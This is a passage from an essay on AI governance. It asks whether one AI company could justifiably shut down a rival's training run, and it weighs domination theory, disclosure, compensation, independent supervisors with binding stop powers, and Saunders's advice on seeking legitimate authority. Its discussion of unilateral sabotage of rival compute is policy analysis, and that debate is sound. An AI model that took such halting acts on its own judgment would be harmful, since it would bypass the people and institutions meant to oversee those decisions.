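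This reply works well against the company because the company already has staff, a plan and a means of disabling chips, while a crowd that might storm a data center is only a possible group. The electricity company is also organized to act, but contracts, regulators and courts control when it may cut off a customer.

Criminal law provides a similar check on AI companies today, though a weaker one if they could act undetected. A rule that let companies perform small halting acts on their own judgment would remove much of that check. So if lawmakers adopted the low-floor premise, it would increase a company's domination of other developers.

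Some philosophers doubt that the capacity to interfere is the right test for domination. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that this test either counts far too many cases as domination or ends up being about interference after all, and she separates domination from opportunistic power. On her view, a single improvised shutdown might be more like a mugging than like having a master, though it would still be an interference that needed justifying. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that Niko Kolodny objects to having another individual as one's master but does not tie the complaint closely to freedom. A critic of the company could therefore reject Pettit's theory of freedom and still object to one laboratory being master of the rest.

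### What would make the company's judgment easier to trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, with something to lose by failing to act. They were writing about laboratories' control over their own AI, but the definition also applies to a planned shutdown. Someone outside the company would need to be able to find out about the plan, object to it, block it and turn the chips back on.

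Disclosure can help others check whether the act is minimal. The company could record its evidence, the alternatives it rejected, its staff's objections and the name of the person who made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to make such records before they act, so that an objection can still change the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary, which would help if the evidence contained trade secrets or dangerous technical details. But if nobody outside the company learns of the plan until the chips stop, disclosure only helps people assign blame.

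Restarting development automatically on a fixed date would help limit how long a halt lasts, but the company would still choose when to begin the halt and could later begin another.

Having to pay compensation would give the company something to lose. But two weeks' lost rent at a site like Colossus 1 is only about a thousandth of the $517 billion that Anthropic may have committed to computing in eleven months, by one estimate Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. A very rich company might accept that price, particularly if the shutdown won it customers. Having to pause its own comparable run for the same two weeks would do more to remove that temptation.

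Outside review could help most if the reviewers can prevent the act. Rosenbacke and colleagues think three features make bank supervision work: the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows how a warning can escalate into an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act. They found no laboratory that had described an outsider with the power to stop anything. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear controls, research ethics boards and export rules rely on binding decisions, and that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain people determined to go ahead.

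Karpf doubts that reviewers inside a laboratory could stay independent without government backing. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so poorly paid evaluators would eventually apply for one, and well-paid evaluators would depend on money from Anthropic's backers. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about starting with contracts. They would pay evaluators from a pooled fund, and they cite the New York banks that let their clearing house examine and expel members before the United States had a central bank. They also accept that a laboratory could withdraw from such a contract just when oversight was needed, and that lasting oversight therefore needs a law. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they too have an interest in the subject.

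A contract that lets an outsider stop a developer's training runs above a set size could replace some halting acts. Because the developer agreed to this in advance, such a stop would not be a halting act. The outsider could impose a short emergency stop, an independent body would decide whether to extend it, and the developer could appeal quickly. A worried rival could take its evidence to the outsider.

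The outsider might also fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used the strongest of its broad powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A company that expected the outsider to fail in the same way over a training run would have a serious complaint. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record their decisions *not* to act and let others review them. This might help before a catastrophe if the review were fast enough.

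In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, advises people who can't get ideal authorization to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" for their decisions as circumstances allow. For risks to the whole world, that ideally means involving other countries and the public, and at a minimum people who have no conflict of interest. Saunders accepts that consultation has to stop somewhere, because it takes time and can reveal secrets to an enemy. But he argues that fear of leaks should rest on a specific threat supported by current intelligence, and that people can ask about hypothetical cases in advance without revealing a real plan.

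The company could follow much of this advice now by describing a hypothetical training run to regulators in several countries and asking what evidence would persuade them to stop it, who would give the order and how quickly. Their answers might reveal an authority the company didn't know about. If they had no answer, legislators would at least learn of the gap before an emergency.

The weakness of this principle is that the company itself would judge what circumstances allow. A company that had decided to act could always conclude that it had no time to consult anyone else. Saunders avoids this problem in the case of sabotage, because he would not condone sabotage by anyone other than a government. Nor would he condone it today, though he thinks it might be better than a reckless race if some party were behaving recklessly.
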